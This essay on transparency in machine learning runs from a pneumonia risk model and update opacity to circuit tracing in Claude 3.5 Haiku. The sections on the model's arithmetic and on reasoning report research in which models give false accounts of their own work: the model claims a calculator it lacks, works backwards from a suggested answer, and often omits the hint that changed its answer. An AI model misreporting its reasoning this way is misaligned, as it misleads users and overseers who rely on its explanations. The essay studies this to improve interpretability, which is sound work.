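An insurer might not need to know where a pattern in the model came from. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to forecast what will happen to patients under the usual care. But a hospital that uses the score to decide who gets that care may change the conditions that produced the pattern. Its staff therefore have a reason to ask where the pattern came from, even if they can already predict every score.

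When researchers correct the asthma term by hand, their decision, not the training records, explains its new value. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model would be less reliable, because the terms for related facts can change to make up for the missing one. For example, the records also include wheezing, and the new model might lower a patient's risk score for that instead.

### Changing an input and changing a patient

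The model also gives a lower risk score to patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody measured. This substance builds up when the kidneys fail, and hospital staff enter 0 if they haven't tested for it or assume that it is normal. If a doctor orders the test and the result is 100, the patient's score goes up, though her kidneys are no worse than before the test. The entry is a cause of the score that a doctor can change without changing the patient's health.

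A change to a patient can also affect more than one entry. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn about this for people who want a decision reversed. In their loan example, which Beckers later used, a higher income also brings higher savings. In another example, farmers are told that their rice would yield more on higher ground. But the air gets about 1°C colder with every 100 metres of elevation, so moving the field uphill may not improve the yield.

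Karimi and colleagues prove when advice taken directly from a counterfactual is safe. If a person changes only the facts the counterfactual mentions, she will in general end up in the situation it describes only if none of her other facts depend on those she changes. To deal with all other cases, they replace the search for the smallest change in the inputs with a search for the cheapest set of actions. Working out the effect of an action takes three steps, which a deliberately crude pneumonia score can illustrate:

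total = −2 + 0.5 × (temperature − 37) + 0.02 × (heart rate − 80)

A patient has a temperature of 40°C and a heart rate of 120, so her total is 0.3 and her risk is 57%. Suppose the hospital admits anyone above 30%. If someone changes only the temperature entry to 38°C, her total falls to −0.7 and her risk to 33%, so the hospital would still admit her.

But fever also speeds up the heart. Suppose a person's heart rate is 80, plus 10 for every degree above 37, plus an amount that varies from person to person. The steps are then:

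1. Work out the personal amount from her present values. Fever accounts for 30 of the 40 extra beats, so hers is 10.
2. Set her temperature to 38, as a fever-reducing drug would.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on temperature. Her heart rate becomes 80 + 10 + 10 = 100.

Her total is now −1.1 and her risk is 25%, so the hospital sends her home. The person who edited only the temperature entry got the decision wrong.

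However, the drug has not treated the infection, which limits how far recourse can help here. An applicant who gets her loan has what she wanted, even if she is no better at repaying it than before. But a patient wants to survive, and an action that improves her score may not change her risk of dying, or may increase it by keeping her out of hospital. She would need to know how the drug affects the disease as well as the model's inputs.

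The calculation also depends on knowing how the facts about a person affect one another and on there being no hidden common causes. Karimi and colleagues assume both, and also that these relationships stay the same over time. Doctors rarely know the relationships this precisely, but a rough idea of what else will change is better than assuming that nothing will.

### Comparing a model with known causes

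In the 1990s, the researchers discovered the asthma pattern because somebody read a rule and found it odd. *The causal transparency framework* (Marko, Neagu and Anand, 2026) proposes a more systematic check. Auditors use earlier research to draw a graph of what causes what, then compare a model's behaviour with it. The framework measures how well the model's drivers match the graph, how complex the model's structure is, how certain its decisions are, and how stable those decisions are when the auditors intervene on the inputs.

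The researchers applied the framework to four families of models and two datasets. COMPAS contains records of American defendants and whether they were later arrested again, and MIMIC-III contains records of intensive-care patients. On COMPAS, models that can learn curved and combined effects had a structure more than seven times as complex as that of logistic regression, by the framework's measure, but predicted hardly any better, with an AUC of about 0.73. This agrees with Rudin's suspicion that people often accept an opaque model for little gain in accuracy.

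Marko and colleagues also found that two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, gave most of the credit to causes close to the decision. Suppose the police patrol one district more heavily, so its residents have more arrests on their records. Attributing a resident's high risk score to previous arrests is correct, but it hides the district's influence. The framework flagged where the models' pathways differed from the graph's, which may be a sign that traits such as race have a hidden influence. For predicting deaths in intensive care, it prioritized bodily measurements that doctors can act on over demographic facts that nobody can change.

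Auditors using this approach would probably have caught the asthma rule if their graph had an arrow from asthma to a higher risk of death. But if they had also drawn arrows from asthma to intensive care and from intensive care to survival, they might have expected a lower risk. The result depends on what the auditors already know, so Marko and colleagues say that the framework generates hypotheses and doesn't validate causal claims.

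They measure how well a model matches known causes and call this transparency, but Vaassen defines transparency differently. Anyone can read the asthma term in the 2015 model and see how it affects the score, however badly it matches the medical facts. A neural network could match those facts closely even if nobody understood its scores. Still, such a match can make a model more transparent to people who know the subject. The lung specialist will predict a model's scores more easily if it treats asthma the way she does, but this won't help a patient who knows nothing about lungs.

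### Learning about pneumonia from a model

A doctor might hope that studying a model will teach her something about pneumonia itself. Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to this kind of understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model with the thing it is about, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. While the link remains uncertain, Sullivan holds, the model can only show how something might happen. In later work, Sullivan adds that the higher-level features a model relies on matter more than the inner details of how it works. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, raises doubts about Sullivan's view, which compares machine learning models with scientists' toy models.

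The pneumonia model fits this well. Its asthma term is fully readable, and there is good evidence that it reflects how often asthmatics died under the care they received. The records contain no evidence that asthma protects anyone, because hardly any asthmatics went without that care. A more transparent model would not supply this evidence. Researchers would have to withhold treatment from some asthmatics to collect the data directly, which Caruana rightly calls unethical, so they must rely on what doctors know about asthma from other sources.

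Sullivan's view therefore covers the step from explaining a score to explaining a disease, which Vaassen's definition leaves out. But the two kinds of understanding are harder to separate in practice. The researchers discovered that the link between score and disease was weak only because they could read the rule, and the more accurate neural networks had no such rule for them to read. Sullivan partly allows for this in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that people need both more transparency and stronger outside evidence when mistakes would be more serious. By that standard, the decision not to use the networks on patients was sensible.

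### When the same patient gets a new score

Suppose a hospital uses the unrepaired model. It stops sending asthmatics to intensive care, and 18% of them die. Two years later, the developers retrain the model on recent patients. Because asthmatics now die more often than others, the new version adds about 0.57 for asthma. If nothing else in the model has changed, the woman who scored 21% would score 39%.

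A model may also need retraining for more ordinary reasons. Hatherley (2025) explains in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that a model becomes less accurate when its users' data no longer resemble the data it learned from. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, or wealthier people with different illnesses may move into the area. If a celebrity announces that she has a rare disease, many more people may ask their doctors about it.

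Retraining creates a problem that Hatherley calls update opacity, in which experts who inspect a model can't say why the current version gives a different output for the same input than an earlier version did. In Hatherley's example, a doctor sees two patients who are alike in every relevant way, one before an update and one after it, and the system diagnoses them differently. She can't assume the later diagnosis is better, because an update may improve a model overall but make it worse for some patients.

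In Vaassen's terms, she fails to grasp why the outcome changed. The facts about the two patients are the same, so they can't explain the change, but the versions of the model are different. If she ran the old version on the second patient's data, she would get the old diagnosis, so the version is a causal factor. People can usually ignore it, as they ignore oxygen when they explain a fire, but once the version changes, they need to be told about it.

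Hatherley treats update opacity as a form of inference opacity, the philosopher Anders Søgaard's term for experts' inability to say why a model gives a certain output for a certain input. Søgaard distinguishes this from training opacity, the inability to say how a model's settings came from its training data. The asthma example involves both. A doctor who compares the old and new graphs can see that asthma used to lower the score and now raises it. To understand why, she has to know that the newer records contain more deaths among asthmatics. She also has to know about the change in care to avoid repeating the hospital's mistake.

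Hatherley argues that existing explanation methods can't reduce update opacity, because each explanation concerns only the current version. This seems too strong, because if the hospital has kept the old version, a doctor can get an explanation from each and compare them. Testers can also run both versions on the same thousand files to find out which patients' scores changed. Hatherley recommends research into methods that would make such comparisons automatically, but warns that they would be approximate and give busy doctors even more to read.

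Readable models make comparison easier, and Hatherley suggests that using them could eliminate update opacity. That may be too optimistic for a model with 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues note that terms for related facts can shift when the data change. A doctor might therefore find small differences in thirty graphs and struggle to tell which mattered for her patient.

Developers can also try to change less with each update. Hatherley describes a compatibility score, the proportion of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right about 900 patients in 1,000 and the new one about 930, but the new one is wrong about 45 of the original 900. The compatibility is 855/900, or 95%, and doctors had good reason to trust the system about the 45 patients it now gets wrong. Requiring higher compatibility usually means a smaller improvement.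 It can also preserve mistakes, since the unrepaired pneumonia model was "right" about asthmatics for as long as they received intensive care.

### Transparent when?

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, bring the idea closer to Vaassen's definition. They hold that update opacity depends on who is using the system and in what circumstances. A user needs only enough understanding to identify why the output changed and act accordingly, not a complete account of the mechanism. She may lack this understanding because nobody kept a record of the update, because she can't get the record in time, or because the record is too technical for her. For example, a doctor in an emergency may be allowed to read the documentation but not have time to.

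They also reject telling everyone about every update, since people would soon stop reading the notices. They propose that developers measure several aspects of a system over time, such as its accuracy and its resistance to unusual data, and sort the results into a few levels. In their simplest example, accuracy above 0.9 puts a system in the top level, and a fall below that line would call for action. An update can also matter to users while the system stays in the same level, so they add a separate threshold for informing people. The AI Act alone isn't enough, because it requires a new assessment only when a change alters a high-risk system's purpose, or when an unplanned change affects compliance. A routine retraining that was planned and documented may therefore go ahead without one.

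The asthma example shows why the separate threshold is needed. If one patient in twenty has asthma, asthmatic patients' scores could nearly double while the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. A change should trigger a notice when it would lead doctors to treat a group of patients differently, and developers will need doctors' help to recognise these groups.

Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person at a given time, but Vaassen's definition mentions only the person. Suppose a doctor can predict almost every score in May, and the hospital installs the new version in June without telling her. Her predictions for asthmatics are now wrong, although she has forgotten nothing, and she probably doesn't suspect it. Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people and a system together performed much worse after an update until the people had learned how the new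 version behaved. Whether the doctor is in a position to grasp the new scores depends on how quickly she could find out about the change. If a short notice on her screen would be enough, the model may be as transparent to her by the end of June as it was in May.

Specifying the date on which a person asks is not enough, however, because she may be asking about an earlier version of the model. Suppose the woman with asthma went to the hospital in May, the model scored her at 21%, and the hospital sent her home, where she died. In September her daughter asks why the score was so low. The staff may understand the September version perfectly and be able to show her that asthma raises a patient's risk a good deal in that version, but this would be a false explanation of her mother's score. If the hospital has deleted the May version and the records behind it, the May score is now more opaque to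 everyone than it was on the day the model produced it.

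## A language model that adds two numbers

People can ask a language model to explain its own outcomes, which nobody could do with the pneumonia model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. Asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the calculation inside the network, they found that the model had added the numbers in a different way.

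### How researchers build an attribution graph

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. Haiku is a transformer, a network with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with many artificial neurons. These neurons are hard to interpret because a single one may respond to many unrelated things. Perhaps this happens because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

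Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round this by building a more readable stand-in for the network:

1. They train a substitute for the MLP layers, a "cross-layer transcoder". Its units, known as features, each read the network's state at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the MLPs' outputs and penalizes it for activating many features at once. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active for an average token.
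2. They put the features in place of the MLPs, which gives them a "replacement model". For a smaller research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.
3. They adapt the replacement model to a single prompt, such as "36+59=". They copy the original model's attention patterns for that prompt, and add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
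4. They draw a graph whose nodes are the tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the node it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection.
5. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output, label the remaining features by looking at texts in which each is active, and group similar ones by hand.

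The result is an attribution graph. Suppose one feature stands for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". It receives 3 from a feature for "ends in 6" and 3 from a feature for "ends in 9", and it becomes active only when its total input exceeds 5. It is therefore active for 36 + 59, where it receives 6, but not for 36 + 52, where it receives 3. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a feature's inputs add up, so the arrows leading to it fully account for its activity.

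After the third step, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the outputs match because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are good. Even a transcoder whose features never became active would produce the same match, because the error nodes would then contain the MLPs' entire output.

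### Rough size and last digit

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel routes. One runs from features for the numbers' approximate sizes, through a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, to "the sum is near 92". The other runs from features for the exact last digits, through a feature for adding a 6 and a 9, to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95.

The features in the middle work like entries in an addition table, which the network has memorized for single digits, as many people have. Ameisen and colleagues explain why it needs them. A feature's input is the sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. So if f(x, y) is the input that a feature receives for x + y,

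f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

Suppose a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, and the feature is active whenever that input is above zero. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two inputs have a positive total. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, because they are made of the same four contributions, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature that is active only when the sum is 5 therefore can't work directly from the two numbers.

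All of this describes the replacement model. To test whether Haiku works the same way, the researchers intervened on Haiku itself, reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit route but left the features for "near 92" mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size route and left the last-digit route unchanged.

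The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the network had used the 9 twice. But when the researchers suppressed the 9 instead, the answer was 91, not the 92 expected if the network had used the 6 twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into these particular numbers.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts that contain no sum. One such text is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku predicted that the year would be 1995, which is 36 more than 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the last digit depends robustly on these features, both in typed sums and in other texts.

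### Two explanations of one sum

We can compare the model's own account with the graph by asking what a reader of each could work out:

| Question | From the model's account | From the graph and the interventions |
|---|---|---|
| What if the second number were 58? | 94 | 94 |
| What if someone disabled the last-digit features? | The carry would be lost, so the tens would come to 8 | The rough size, near 92, would survive |
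| Would the same features affect the year in a citation? | No answer | Yes, its last digit |
| Could the model add two twelve-digit numbers? | Yes, if it carried correctly each time | No answer |

For the first question, the false account is as good as the true one. A reader needs neither, because anyone who knows that Haiku adds small numbers correctly can predict the answer. The two numbers are causes of the output, and addition is the pattern that connects them to it. By the standard of the volume knob, most adults grasp why the model answered 95 without knowing anything about its features. As with the climate simulation, the outcome can be explained at several levels of description, and the simplest explanation is enough for someone who only wants the sum.

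The accounts differ on what happens in between. The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because the school method would also give 98 if someone misread the 6 as a 9. The better evidence that the network doesn't carry is that "near 92" remained without the last digits. In the school method, a person has to add 6 and 9 before getting from 8 tens to 9.

Someone who believes the model's explanation is therefore right about how the answer depends on the inputs but wrong about the steps that caused it. This mistake doesn't harm a child who wants to learn addition, but it could mislead an engineer deciding whether to trust the model with longer sums, because the school method works for numbers of any length and a rough estimate of size may not.

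Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's account is wrong because it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its explanations imitate its training texts, where people describe carrying the one. Its method of adding developed as training adjusted its weights to give better answers, and nothing in that process required the explanations to match the method.

### Whether models mention what changed their answers

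Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In the first, Haiku had to compute the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really did use the square root of 64. In the second, it had to compute the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

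The third example needed the same cosine, multiplied by 5, but the prompt added that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though it is about 0.76. In the graph, a path led to 0.8 from the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning arrived at those instead. When they suggested other answers to the square root problem, Haiku still answered 8.

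Varying the suggestion doesn't require an attribution graph, so researchers can do it on a large scale. They add a hint to a question, select the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and count how often the model's stated reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans tested cues such as a professor's opinion the same year. R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning.

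These rates vary too much with the model and the hint to give a general figure for how honest models' explanations are, but they show that stated reasons often leave out a cause that we know made the difference. A reader who relied on such an explanation would get the most important what-if question wrong, because she would expect the model to give the same answer without the hint. She might still answer other what-if questions correctly.

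### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This estimate is informal, since it depends on what they found satisfying. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Some failures come from copying the attention patterns instead of explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph accurately traces the answer "B" to features that respond to the text after "(B)". But the model recognized 1945 as correct through attention, so the graph doesn't show how it did so, which is the step that most needs explaining.

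In other cases the transcoder misses too much. When someone asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. The graphs also show only active features. A model may answer a question about a famous athlete partly because his name suppresses "can't answer" features, which the graph then omits.

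Even a successful graph can be too large to understand. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared several degrees of pruning. "Completeness" is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can probably take in 27 nodes more easily than 236, but the 27 account for much less. The diagrams in the published examples are simpler still. The researchers drew them by hand and left out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate the prompt is about maths. They deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain.

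The labels can also be wrong. The researchers first took the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 often followed in the texts where it was active. They could correct this mistake because they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to find.

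The interventions are a coarse check too. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, at whichever layers had the largest effect, and checked whether other features became more or less active. When they compared the replacement model with the original in more detail, a change had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers.

### Progress since 2025

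Several groups have since built their own attribution graphs and reproduced many of the findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also supports the method, but suggests that different tools may divide the same computation into different parts. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers described in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, how to include attention in the graphs, which lets researchers investigate cases like the question about the war.

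Transcoders have improved more slowly. The usual measures are completeness and a stricter "replacement score", which counts only influence that researchers can trace through features back to the prompt. Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps, and at each step 90% of the input comes from the previous node and 10% from an error. Its completeness is 0.9, but its replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reported an average completeness of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617 for a new transcoder on 100 prompts, so nearly two-fifths of the influence on the output came from error nodes.

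Graphs with higher scores may still show the wrong steps. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct route to Austin. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, tested transcoders on a small artificial network whose workings were known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a set of single steps that produced the same behaviour. A graph made with transcoders might therefore show a direct route from Dallas to Austin even if the model always went through Texas.

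An even simpler example appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread in August 2025. A network can calculate the absolute value of a number with two units, one for positive numbers and one for negative ones. A transcoder can learn to give the same outputs in a different way. For instance, if −7 came up very often in training, a separate feature could memorize that its absolute value is 7.

Some researchers hope to avoid such problems by training networks with very few connections, which are easier to interpret. But *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that the circuits extracted from these networks may not match the real computation either.

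Labels also remain a weak point. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that are active when someone asks a Claude model what colour grass is. Both respond to text about green and make the word "green" more likely. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the other does nothing, apparently because that feature deals with the numerical codes for colours on web pages.

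The researchers then gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts in which the features were active. The score improved to 0.355 when it had information about each feature's connections and the words it promoted. So a label based on when a feature is active is a poor guide to what the feature causes.

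*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, says it is still unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the most serious ways AI systems could fail.

### When a simple model correctly describes a network

Many researchers use the theory of causal abstraction to decide whether a simple description of a network, such as the one with two routes to 95, is correct. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if we can translate the states of the network's units into values of the model's variables, and interventions on the two then have matching effects. If we change the network and translate the result, we should get the same values that the simple model gives after the corresponding change.

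Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. Someone proposes that it first calculates P = a + b, then adds c, and that a certain group of units holds P. An "interchange intervention" tests this by copying the state of those units from one run to another:

1. Run the network on a source input, say 4, 5 and 9, and record the state of the units.
2. Run it on a base input, say 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the units with the recorded state.
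3. Compare the network's answer with the simple model's. Taking P from the source and c from the base gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

If the network answers 12, it passes. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests that it passes.

Now suppose the units actually hold b + c, and the network adds a afterwards. Copying them from the source puts 14 into the base run, so the network answers 1 + 14 = 15, which is not what the wrong proposal predicts. But if the source had been 4, 5 and 6, the units would have held 11, and the network would have answered 12, exactly as the wrong proposal predicts. This happens whenever a and c differ by the same amount between the two inputs, which has a probability of 0.067 with random digits. A single pair could therefore mislead a researcher, but over many pairs the wrong proposal would score about 7% and the right one 100%.

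Real networks usually score somewhere in between, and researchers disagree about how to interpret this. If abstraction is all or nothing, a single failure means that the simple model is wrong, but if it comes in degrees, it can be measured in several ways. Suppose a network gives the predicted answer in 99 tests out of 100 and is off by 10 in the other. Its accuracy is 99% and its average error is 0.1, but its largest error is 10. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes some proposals based on the average error and others based on the largest.

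Lorenz and Tull (2026) say in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no consensus about which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They add a stricter notion that requires each separate mechanism in the simple model to correspond to some part of the network, but they leave open how often real examples satisfy it.

A graded notion seems more useful here, since Woodward requires only that an explanation be roughly true and Vaassen treats transparency as a matter of degree. But an average can hide which cases fail, as it did for the tenants. If one case in 100 fails and the failures always involve a carry, an engineer needs to know that more than the score.

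### Different explanations with perfect scores

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. Imagine a network with one unit for each of the three digits, a, b and c, and an output that adds all three at once. Someone who thinks the network adds a and b first can say that the units for a and b jointly hold the partial sum. If she copies the values of both units from a source run, the answer always changes as she predicts. Someone who thinks the network adds b and c first can say the same about the units for b and c, and he will also score 100%.

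Both descriptions are right about how the answer depends on the units, so a reader of either could correctly predict what would happen if somebody changed the units it mentions. But if they are read as claims about which addition the network does first, they contradict each other, and both are wrong. This ambiguity may often be harmless for Vaassen's purposes, because people can grasp a dependence without knowing the order of the steps. It matters to anyone looking for where the network stores a partial sum, because there is no such place.

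Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence usually supports a class of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. If disabling a circuit changes a model's answers, researchers can conclude that the circuit affects the answers to the prompts they tried, but not that it is *the* mechanism or that it will matter for other prompts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, similarly argue that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms, and that matching is necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation.

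Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from May 2026, gives another description of how a language model adds. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents each number by its positions on several circles, each for the remainder after division by a different number. For 36 + 59, the circle for 2 would give 0 + 1 = 1. The circle for 5 would give 1 + 4 = 5, which wraps around to 0, and the circle for 10 would give 6 + 9 = 15, which wraps around to 5. A circle for 100 would give the full answer, 95, but large circles are imprecise.

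The same part of the network also handles questions about months, by turning August into 8, adding, and turning the result back into a month. Goodfire's researchers changed the month in the answer by moving the network's state along all the circles together, but they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size. They call their account compelling but incomplete.

This needn't conflict with the account of Haiku. A position on the circle for 10 gives the last digit, and an imprecise position on the circle for 100 gives a rough size. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show much the same method that earlier research on circles found, in a more precise and a less precise version. But Llama and Haiku are different networks, so they may add differently.

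Because a false explanation can pass a test, Méloux and colleagues checked whether more than thirty measures could distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones. They took ten simulated systems for which people agree on the correct explanation, then deliberately spoiled either the system or the explanation. Only measures based on interventions reliably detected the spoiled explanations, and only if the interventions also changed parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation. Suppose someone explains a network in terms of three units, but a fourth unit sometimes adds 10 to the answer. Changing the fourth unit would reveal the error, even if tests on the other three never did.

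The researchers' own measure includes such a check and passed every test, sometimes with only 30 sampled interventions. They point out that even perfect interchange-intervention accuracy is not enough, because it checks only the final output, and the intermediate steps may still be wrong. Their results are encouraging, but they knew the correct explanation of each system and how its parts corresponded to the explanation's variables, and nobody knows this about Haiku.

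Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks share an explanation, which avoids the problem of finding the correct one. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, and made 100 networks that follow each procedure. Four of the procedures sort the list first, and two count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of the networks' internal states was 0.43 among those that sort, and 0.01 between those that sort and those that count. So explanations, too, can be more or less alike. But a high score doesn't reveal what the shared explanation is, so it doesn't make either network more transparent to a person until someone explains one of them.

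### Understanding from models that are partly false

Researchers seem to understand Haiku's arithmetic better because of the replacement model, even though it is not a true description of Haiku. Its features don't exist as separate parts of the original network, its attention patterns are copied from Haiku, and without error nodes it would often give different answers.

The philosopher Andrés Páez argued in 2019 that people often understand machine learning systems in this way. An explanation normally has to be true, and Páez thinks true explanations are impossible for many of these systems. But people can gain understanding from simplified models that are partly false. For example, students understand a good deal about gases from a theory in which molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. If Páez is right, Vaassen's definition sets the wrong standard, because a correct causal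 explanation may not be the most useful route to understanding.

In 2021, Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that complexity doesn't prevent anyone from explaining a network's outputs in the same ways as other phenomena, including by their causes. The explanation may be very hard to understand, but it is still an explanation. They say people need an interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may cover only part of the original or only approximate it. On this view, a simplified model is a way to make a causal explanation accessible rather than an alternative to it.

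Both sides can find support in the replacement model. Páez can point out that the researchers would probably never have found the two routes without it, and that they used it knowing it was inaccurate. But they treated its graphs as hypotheses. They came to believe that Haiku handles size and last digit separately only after they had intervened on Haiku itself and seen one route keep working without the other. The fact they now understand is about what depends on what in the original network, which is what a causal explanation should contain.

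Some researchers would go further than Páez. Supporters of "pragmatic interpretability" judge methods by measurable success at useful tasks and care less about explaining models. Joshi and colleagues, who describe this movement, reply that researchers still need causal analysis to predict when success on one set of prompts will carry over to others.

Whether a falsehood matters depends on the what-if questions someone wants to answer. The simplified pendulum equation is false but gives nearly the right answers for small swings. Similarly, a graph that merges ten similar features into one leaves a reader's predictions about the sum unchanged. A graph that ran straight from Dallas to Austin would also simplify the truth and still give the correct capital. But a reader relying on it would expect the answer to stay the same if someone replaced the features for Texas with those for California.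 When Lindsey and colleagues did this, Haiku answered "Sacramento".
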